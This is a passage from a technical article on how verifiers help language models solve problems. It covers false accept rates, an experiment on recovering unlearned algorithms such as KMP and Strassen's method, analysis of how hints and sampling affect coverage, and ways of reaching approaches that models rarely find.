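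When a verifier can confirm successes, it is better to move on from solved problems and favor the unsolved ones that look most promising. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the small model Pythia-1.4B solved 14% of a set of competition problems when it tried the unsolved ones in turn, and 27% when a related model's past results guided the choice. Without such information about individual problems, no policy in the study did better than trying the unsolved problems in turn.

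The benefit depended heavily on the false accept rate. On four sets of hard problems, where models succeeded in 1% to 9% of attempts, a false accept rate of 2% removed about 40% of the gain, and a rate of 5% removed almost all of it. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, because the model can try again after a false rejection, whereas a false accept ends work on the problem. At a 5% false accept rate, a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of ending with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

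Some systems use the verifier earlier, to choose among the generator's next steps. Beam search, for example, keeps only the partial solutions with the highest scores, so a verifier's mistake can lead the whole search towards one wrong answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice partly random. The system accepts each proposed step with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. The final answer is a majority vote over several complete solutions. With generators of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, this method was more accurate on average than beam search or voting alone.

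Bae's analysis excludes retries that use feedback from a failed attempt, and Iyengar's formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent. A loop that retries using written diagnoses therefore needs separate measurements.

### What to record

The false accept rate should be estimated from the same generator's attempts at problems with known answers and similar difficulty, since the generator and the difficulty both affect the rate. The sample may have to be large. If the generator is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, half of the accepted answers will be correct only if the false accept rate is about 0.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require the verifier to reject all of about 330 independent wrong attempts.

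An acceptance threshold needs rechecking when the generator changes. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one at the same threshold. When the threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the larger model.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, should be measured separately for each round. If most acceptances come early, an overall average can hide a sharp drop in later rounds. Labeling a random sample of the answers accepted in each round would reveal such a drop and show when further rounds are no longer worth the risk.

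The record should also include abstentions, the problems on which the loop ended without an accepted answer. A system that answers 10 problems out of 100 and gets 9 right has higher precision than one that answers all 100 and gets 60 right, but it solves far fewer. If the system returns its last draft when the rounds run out, that draft counts as an answer, not an abstention. Labeling some of the rejected attempts as correct or incorrect, on problems where the system abstained, shows how often the verifier rejected a correct answer.

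## Problems with few correct approaches

A good rule for accepting answers doesn't help if the generator never produces a correct one. This could easily happen in the algorithm experiment, because Zhao and colleagues chose time and memory requirements that rule out the common alternatives to each suppressed algorithm. They read the accepted programs and found none that used a different method. In practice, each task had one correct approach, and a model that never generated it would fail however careful its reasoning was.

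### The ten algorithms it never recovered

Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms whether or not it had a verifier. With the self-verifier, it solved each of those ten at least once in the first round, before the verifier had written anything, so the model didn't need a diagnosis to recover any of them. It never submitted a correct program for the other ten.

The algorithms it never recovered include KMP, which finds a word in a text without going back over letters it has already compared, and Strassen's method for multiplying large matrices. They also include Prim's algorithm and the Boyer–Moore majority vote, the efficient way to find the element that makes up more than half of a list.

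Some of these are hard by human standards, but not all. For most of the algorithms, Zhao and colleagues looked up a matching problem on Luogu, a competitive programming site, and converted the site's difficulty ratings to a scale from 1 to 8. KMP is at level 4, Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms are at level 3, and the majority vote is at level 2. Strassen's algorithm has no rating. The ratings are a poor guide to how hard an algorithm is to invent, because they also cover the work of writing the program, and many of the site's users will have learned the standard methods beforehand.

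The majority vote algorithm shows the difference. It reads the list once, keeping one candidate and a counter. It adds 1 when an element matches the candidate and subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and when the counter is at zero, the next element becomes the candidate. The majority element is always the final candidate because there are too few other elements to cancel all its copies. The program is only a few lines long, but it isn't the obvious solution, which is to count every element in a table. Counting also takes time proportional to the length of the list, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests it failed only because it ran too slowly in practice. A model told that its counting program is too slow may well try to speed up the counting instead of switching methods.

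An April 2026 version of the study covers ten algorithms and gives separate results for each. For seven of them, the table shows the share of 128 trials in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded. The stronger verifier was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the trials with hints used the self-verifier.

| Algorithm | No verifier | Self-verifier | Stronger verifier | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
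| Euclid | 36.7% | 64.8% | 71.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 11.7% | 22.7% | 49.2% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Prim | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Manacher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KMP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Strassen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Manacher's algorithm finds the longest stretch of a text that reads the same in both directions.)

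A verifier seems to have added to coverage only for Prim's algorithm. The 1.6% there is two trials out of 128. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also learned the algorithm, so its diagnoses could have revealed part of it. Nothing similar happened in the later version, which had 20 algorithms.

In the April version, Zhao and colleagues also checked the unlearning by putting the unlearned models through distillation, a further stage of training meant to make forgetting more robust. The models could still recover the same set of algorithms without hints. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that coverage depended on accidental traces left by one unlearning run.

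### Finding an approach and carrying it out

A simple model shows how diagnosis can raise the recovery rate and leave coverage alone. Let *a* now be the chance that a trial finds the right approach at some point, and *b* the chance that it then turns the approach into a working program. Then:

chance that a trial succeeds = a × b

Suppose diagnosis helps the generator fix bugs, raising b from 0.5 to 0.9. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Coverage here means the chance of at least one success in 128 trials.

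| Chance of finding the approach (a) | Success per trial, b = 0.5 | Success per trial, b = 0.9 | Coverage, b = 0.5 | Coverage, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 36% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 6% | 11% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, success nearly doubles, but coverage can't rise because it was already complete. In the last row, there is nothing that better debugging could fix. Diagnosis could add a solved problem to the total only in the middle row, and even there it usually won't with 128 trials. A set of problems split between the first and last rows would produce the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found.

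Diagnosis may also raise the chance that the generator finds the right approach in a given trial. Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of being the right one. The generator would find it in 64% of trials if it produced 20 new ideas in each, but in only 19% if it ran out after four. Preventing thought collapse would then help the generator find the approach as well as carry it out. If each idea has no chance of being right, however, producing more of them doesn't help.

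The Dijkstra figures suggest that something like this did happen. The high-level hint for that task describes the central rule of the algorithm. If we assume that every trial with the hint has the right approach, the 83.6% success rate with the hint estimates b with a self-verifier. Dividing the 22.7% success rate without the hint by 83.6% gives an a of about 0.27. If the stronger verifier had improved only b, success could not have gone above 27%, even with perfect execution. It reached 49.2%, so the stronger verifier must also have helped the generator find the approach. The calculation is rough because a hint can also make the program easier to write, and we can't tell from it whether the verifier prompted a wider search or leaked part of the idea.

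### What the hints show

In the later version of the experiment, a high-level hint raised coverage from 10 of the 20 algorithms to 13, and step-by-step hints raised it to all 20. The generator was the same unlearned model throughout, so it could write a working program for every algorithm at least once when given the steps.

For the three algorithms the model recovered with a high-level hint, a fair reading is that it already had the skill and lacked only the idea. A sentence or two about the approach was enough to produce some successes, although success rates of only 10% to 16% suggest that carrying out the idea was still difficult.

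The evidence is weaker for the other seven, because the step-by-step hints supply much more than an idea. The hint for Dijkstra's algorithm is close to a program in plain English. It lists what to set to zero, what to set to infinity, what to scan for and what to update. A model that succeeds with these instructions has shown that it can translate them into Python, but not that it could have worked out the details from the general approach.

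The high-level hints also differ in how much they reveal. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the hint is nearly the whole method. For Strassen's, it is to divide each matrix into quarters and look for a way to use fewer than eight multiplications of the smaller matrices. A model could understand this hint perfectly and still not find Strassen's discovery, a particular set of seven products that can be added and subtracted to give the answer. One of them is (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂), where the subscripts mark the quarters of the two matrices.

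Strassen's algorithm is also the clearest case where a missing idea can't be the full explanation. Without step-by-step hints, the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with its memory intact, also failed the task in every trial. Speed is probably part of the trouble. A program that divides the matrices down to single numbers makes a huge number of function calls, and in Python these can take more time than the algorithm saves by doing fewer multiplications. The later step-by-step hint addresses this with instructions to switch to ordinary multiplication once the matrices are 32 by 32 or smaller and to run the loops in a particular order, so we can learn little from success with that hint about which part the model had been missing.

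In the April version, the model recovered KMP in only 18.0% of trials with step-by-step instructions, so both finding the method and programming it seem to have been hard.

Results also depend on how the hints are written. In the April version, a high-level hint raised the majority vote from 0% to 87.5%. In the later version, no algorithm that the model recovered only with a high-level hint exceeded 16%, so the majority vote must have fallen far. Zhao and colleagues changed the hints and other parts of the experiment between versions. The 65% coverage figure applies to one particular set of hints.

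A cleaner test would separate the two kinds of help, giving the model only the central idea in one set of trials and only the programming advice in another. The model had lacked the idea if it succeeded only in the first set.

### How many samples a rare step takes

Manacher's algorithm suggests that finding an approach can take a series of discoveries, not the single one assumed so far. In April, the general idea led to no successes, while the detailed steps led to success every time. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of problem mathematically, modeling a solution as a chain of L steps. The generator proposes a next step, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the generator proposes another. The paper's results are theorems, not experiments with language models.

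A generator is α-good on a problem if, after any correct beginning, it has at least probability α of proposing a correct next step. A correct step must make progress as well as be valid. Otherwise, a verifier could accept a series of true statements that don't lead to a solution. Bellman–Ford, for example, is a valid way to find shortest paths but is too slow for the time limit.

Without a verifier, an α-good generator may get all L steps right with a probability of only αᴸ. With a perfect verifier, it can settle each step before going on to the next. The average number of proposals per step is then at most 1/α. To limit the damage from bad luck, Balcan and colleagues set a cap:

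maximum tries per step = (1/α) × ln(NL/δ)

Here N is the number of generators and δ is the highest chance of running out of tries that the user will tolerate. With one generator, the formula follows because the chance that k tries all fail is at most (1 − α)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−αk). At the cap, this bound equals δ/L for each step, so the total over L steps is at most δ. If the system reaches the cap, it answers "I don't know".

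The table shows this calculation for one generator, ten steps and δ = 5%. The last row replaces the perfect verifier with one that accepts every correct step and 0.1% of wrong ones. It uses the formula for accepted answers from the previous section.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tries per step | 10 | 1,000 |
| Maximum tries per step | 53 | 5,299 |
| Average tries for the whole solution | 100 | 10,000 |
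| Chance of a correct solution without a verifier | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Chance that ten accepted steps are all correct, with the imperfect verifier | 91% | 0.1% |

In the first column, a generator with a verifier needs about 100 proposals to reach a solution that it would practically never write in one go. In this sense, verification does let the generator solve new problems, provided the generator sometimes proposes each step and the verifier checks the steps as they come. The verifier in the algorithm experiment read only finished programs, so it couldn't keep a good first step while the generator searched for the second.

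Making the correct step 100 times rarer multiplies the number of tries by 100. The verifier also has to reject far more wrong steps for each correct one. With α = 0.001, the generator proposes 999 wrong steps on average for each correct one, and even a false accept rate of 0.1% lets about one of those wrong steps through. At α = 0 there is no correct step to accept, and the cap becomes infinite.

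The main theorem includes a term for problems like that. It covers a verifier that has learned from experience and still makes some mistakes. If γ is the share of problems on which the generator is α-good, then:

chance of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

The terms ε_c and ε_s limit the chance that the verifier rejects a correct step or accepts a wrong one at any point. Better training can shrink both, but 1 − γ depends only on the generator. With γ at one half, even a perfect verifier guarantees answers to only about half of the problems. The generator might solve some of the others by luck, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of failure.

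The generator may respond to the verifier's past verdicts, but its chance of a correct next step must stay at or above α however many proposals the verifier has rightly rejected. This assumption fits language models badly, because thought collapse and anchoring would both break it. If a generator starts with α = 0.1 but only repeats itself after a few rejections, the remaining tries will fail and the cap of 53 no longer gives any guarantee. Clearing the failed proposals from the prompt is one way to keep the assumption closer to true.

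### Successes on problems with none in 32 attempts

Wu and Raghunathan's results suggest that diagnosis can help a model solve new problems. With the self-trained verifier, Qwen3-8B solved 5.5% of the hardest mathematics problems and 21.0% of the hardest science questions, all of which it had failed in 32 earlier attempts.

However, 32 failures are weak evidence that a success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

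p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 8.9% for n = 32 and 2.3% for n = 128, the n used in the algorithm experiment. A problem in the hardest set could therefore have a true success rate of several percent.

The science results confirm that some did. When Wu and Raghunathan reran Qwen3-8B on the hardest science questions with no verifier, it got 1.5% right. A question with exactly that success rate has a 62% chance of no successes in 32 attempts, so it would pass the filter more often than not.

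Even the rise to 21.0% need not involve any new approaches. Each loop had a first attempt and up to 20 revisions. If every question had a 1.5% success rate, 21 fresh attempts would include a correct answer 27% of the time. The loop would then have found and kept those answers without an oracle, which is valuable but is still a gain in reliability. However, the 1.5% may have come from a few questions. If the generator could originally solve only a fifth of the questions, for example, a perfect score on those would bring the average to only 20%, so some of the successes would have to be on questions it couldn't solve before. The average alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, but counting the successes on each question before and after the loop would.

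The stronger evidence for wider coverage is that pass@k rises over roughly the first ten rounds, because at large k, solving already solved problems more reliably can't raise it. Wu and Raghunathan argue from this that feedback leads to structured exploration and doesn't just sharpen what the generator already does.

Two details limit that conclusion. Wu and Raghunathan measured the rise with a generator trained inside the loop, so it doesn't show what diagnosis does for a generator without that training. Each loop has also made up to 11 attempts by round ten, so some increase would be likely with fresh attempts too. Comparing pass@k after ten revisions with pass@k when each loop instead makes 11 fresh attempts, and the same verifier chooses among them, would separate the effect of revision from that of extra attempts. Wu and Raghunathan made a matched comparison for average success, where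 refinement did better, but not for pass@k.

A running total of solved problems can't fall, but pass@k later declines. It must therefore measure each loop's current solution, and some loops must have replaced correct solutions with wrong ones. Keeping every attempt, not only the latest, makes sense for coverage. Pass@k peaks later on harder problems, which fits the idea that rare approaches take more rounds to find.

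The two experiments may have tested different kinds of failure. Wu and Raghunathan's generator kept everything it had learned about mathematics and science, and a hard problem might need only an unusual combination of familiar methods. Zhao and colleagues trained their generator to avoid one specific idea, then gave it a task that required that idea. The self-trained verifier could also recommend a method. Advice such as "try coordinates" can directly raise the chance of finding a correct approach, while an explanation of a bug can't.

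### Ways to reach other approaches

Running more trials is the simplest remedy when the right approach is rare but possible. With a success rate of p, it takes about 3/p independent trials to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which means 299 trials at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. However, a run of failures alone can't show whether the true rate is 0.1% or zero.

A different generator may have different gaps. In the April version of the algorithm experiment, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, an open model with 14 billion parameters, had an average recovery rate of 3.9% without hints, compared with 21.8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Yet Ministral recovered seven of the ten algorithms and Qwen only five, so a user who chose between them by average recovery rate would have picked the model that recovered fewer algorithms. The two that only Ministral recovered were Prim's algorithm, in 25 trials (19.5%),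 and the majority vote, in two (1.6%). Two trials are few enough that false passes could account for them.

Balcan and colleagues' theory gives a reason to combine generators within a single solution as well. Their guarantee requires only that, at each step, at least one generator in the group has a chance α of supplying that step, and this can be a different generator each time. They give the example of a problem that takes some calculus, then a proof by induction, then a geometric argument. Three specialists could solve it together even if each would always fail alone. The verifier makes this possible by determining which proposal to keep.

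Hints are the most direct way to supply an approach, and in the algorithm experiment they were the only method that clearly increased this model's coverage, but someone has to know what to suggest. A hint can also lower a model's success rate. In the April version, the high-level hint lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success on Gray codes, a way of ordering binary numbers so that neighbors differ in one digit, from 70.3% to 60.9%. For an unsolved problem, an expert or a second model can suggest several directions, and each can have its own set of trials so that one bad suggestion doesn't affect them all.

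Partial scores help when one attempt can be better than another without being fully correct. A system can keep a population of candidate programs, use a language model to modify or combine the best ones, score the results (for example, by running time or solution quality) and repeat. The search can then build on a promising program even if every program so far has failed the final test, and keeping many candidates prevents one failed attempt from anchoring the whole search. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with program search, is the best-known example of automated algorithm discovery. Zhao and colleagues note that such systems have beaten the best human-designed algorithms on selected tasks.

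The method depends on gradual improvements leading from the early attempts to the right approach. This may work for shortest paths, where a program can get faster by avoiding unnecessary updates, but probably not for the majority vote. A program that counts with a table can get faster in many small ways without ever switching to a single candidate and a counter.

The last option is to train the generator on the problem it is trying to solve. Zhao and colleagues tried this in the April version, following *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a 2026 paper by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning for up to 30 steps on each of a task's eight variants. A program received a reward of 1/T, where T was its running time, if its output was correct, and zero otherwise. A correct but slow program therefore received a partial reward, whereas in the normal trials it counted as a failure.

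They applied it to five combinations of algorithm and hint, all of which they had selected because the model had no successes.

| Task and hint | Variants with correct output, before and after | Average running time, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no hint | 0% → 0% | – |
| Manacher, high-level hint | 0% → 0% | – |
| KMP, no hint | 100% → 100% | 2.12 s → 1.80 s |
| Prim, high-level hint | 100% → 100% | 2.22 s → 1.77 s |
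| Strassen, step-by-step hint | 0% → 62.5% | – → 1.35 s |

When the model already had a correct but slow program, training made the program faster. The speedup was not enough for a success on KMP or Prim's algorithm, so gradual improvement seems to have stopped before reaching the right method. On majority vote and Manacher's algorithm, the model wrote no correct programs at the end of training, as one would expect if it almost never wrote one during training and so almost never earned a reward.

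Strassen's algorithm was the only success, with correct programs for five of the eight variants. The hint had already given the model the seven products, so the model learned how to make a known method work. Zhao and colleagues likewise interpret the result as amplifying exploration that a sufficient hint had made possible, rather than creating a new ability. In the later version, with different hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Strassen's algorithm from step-by-step instructions without such training.
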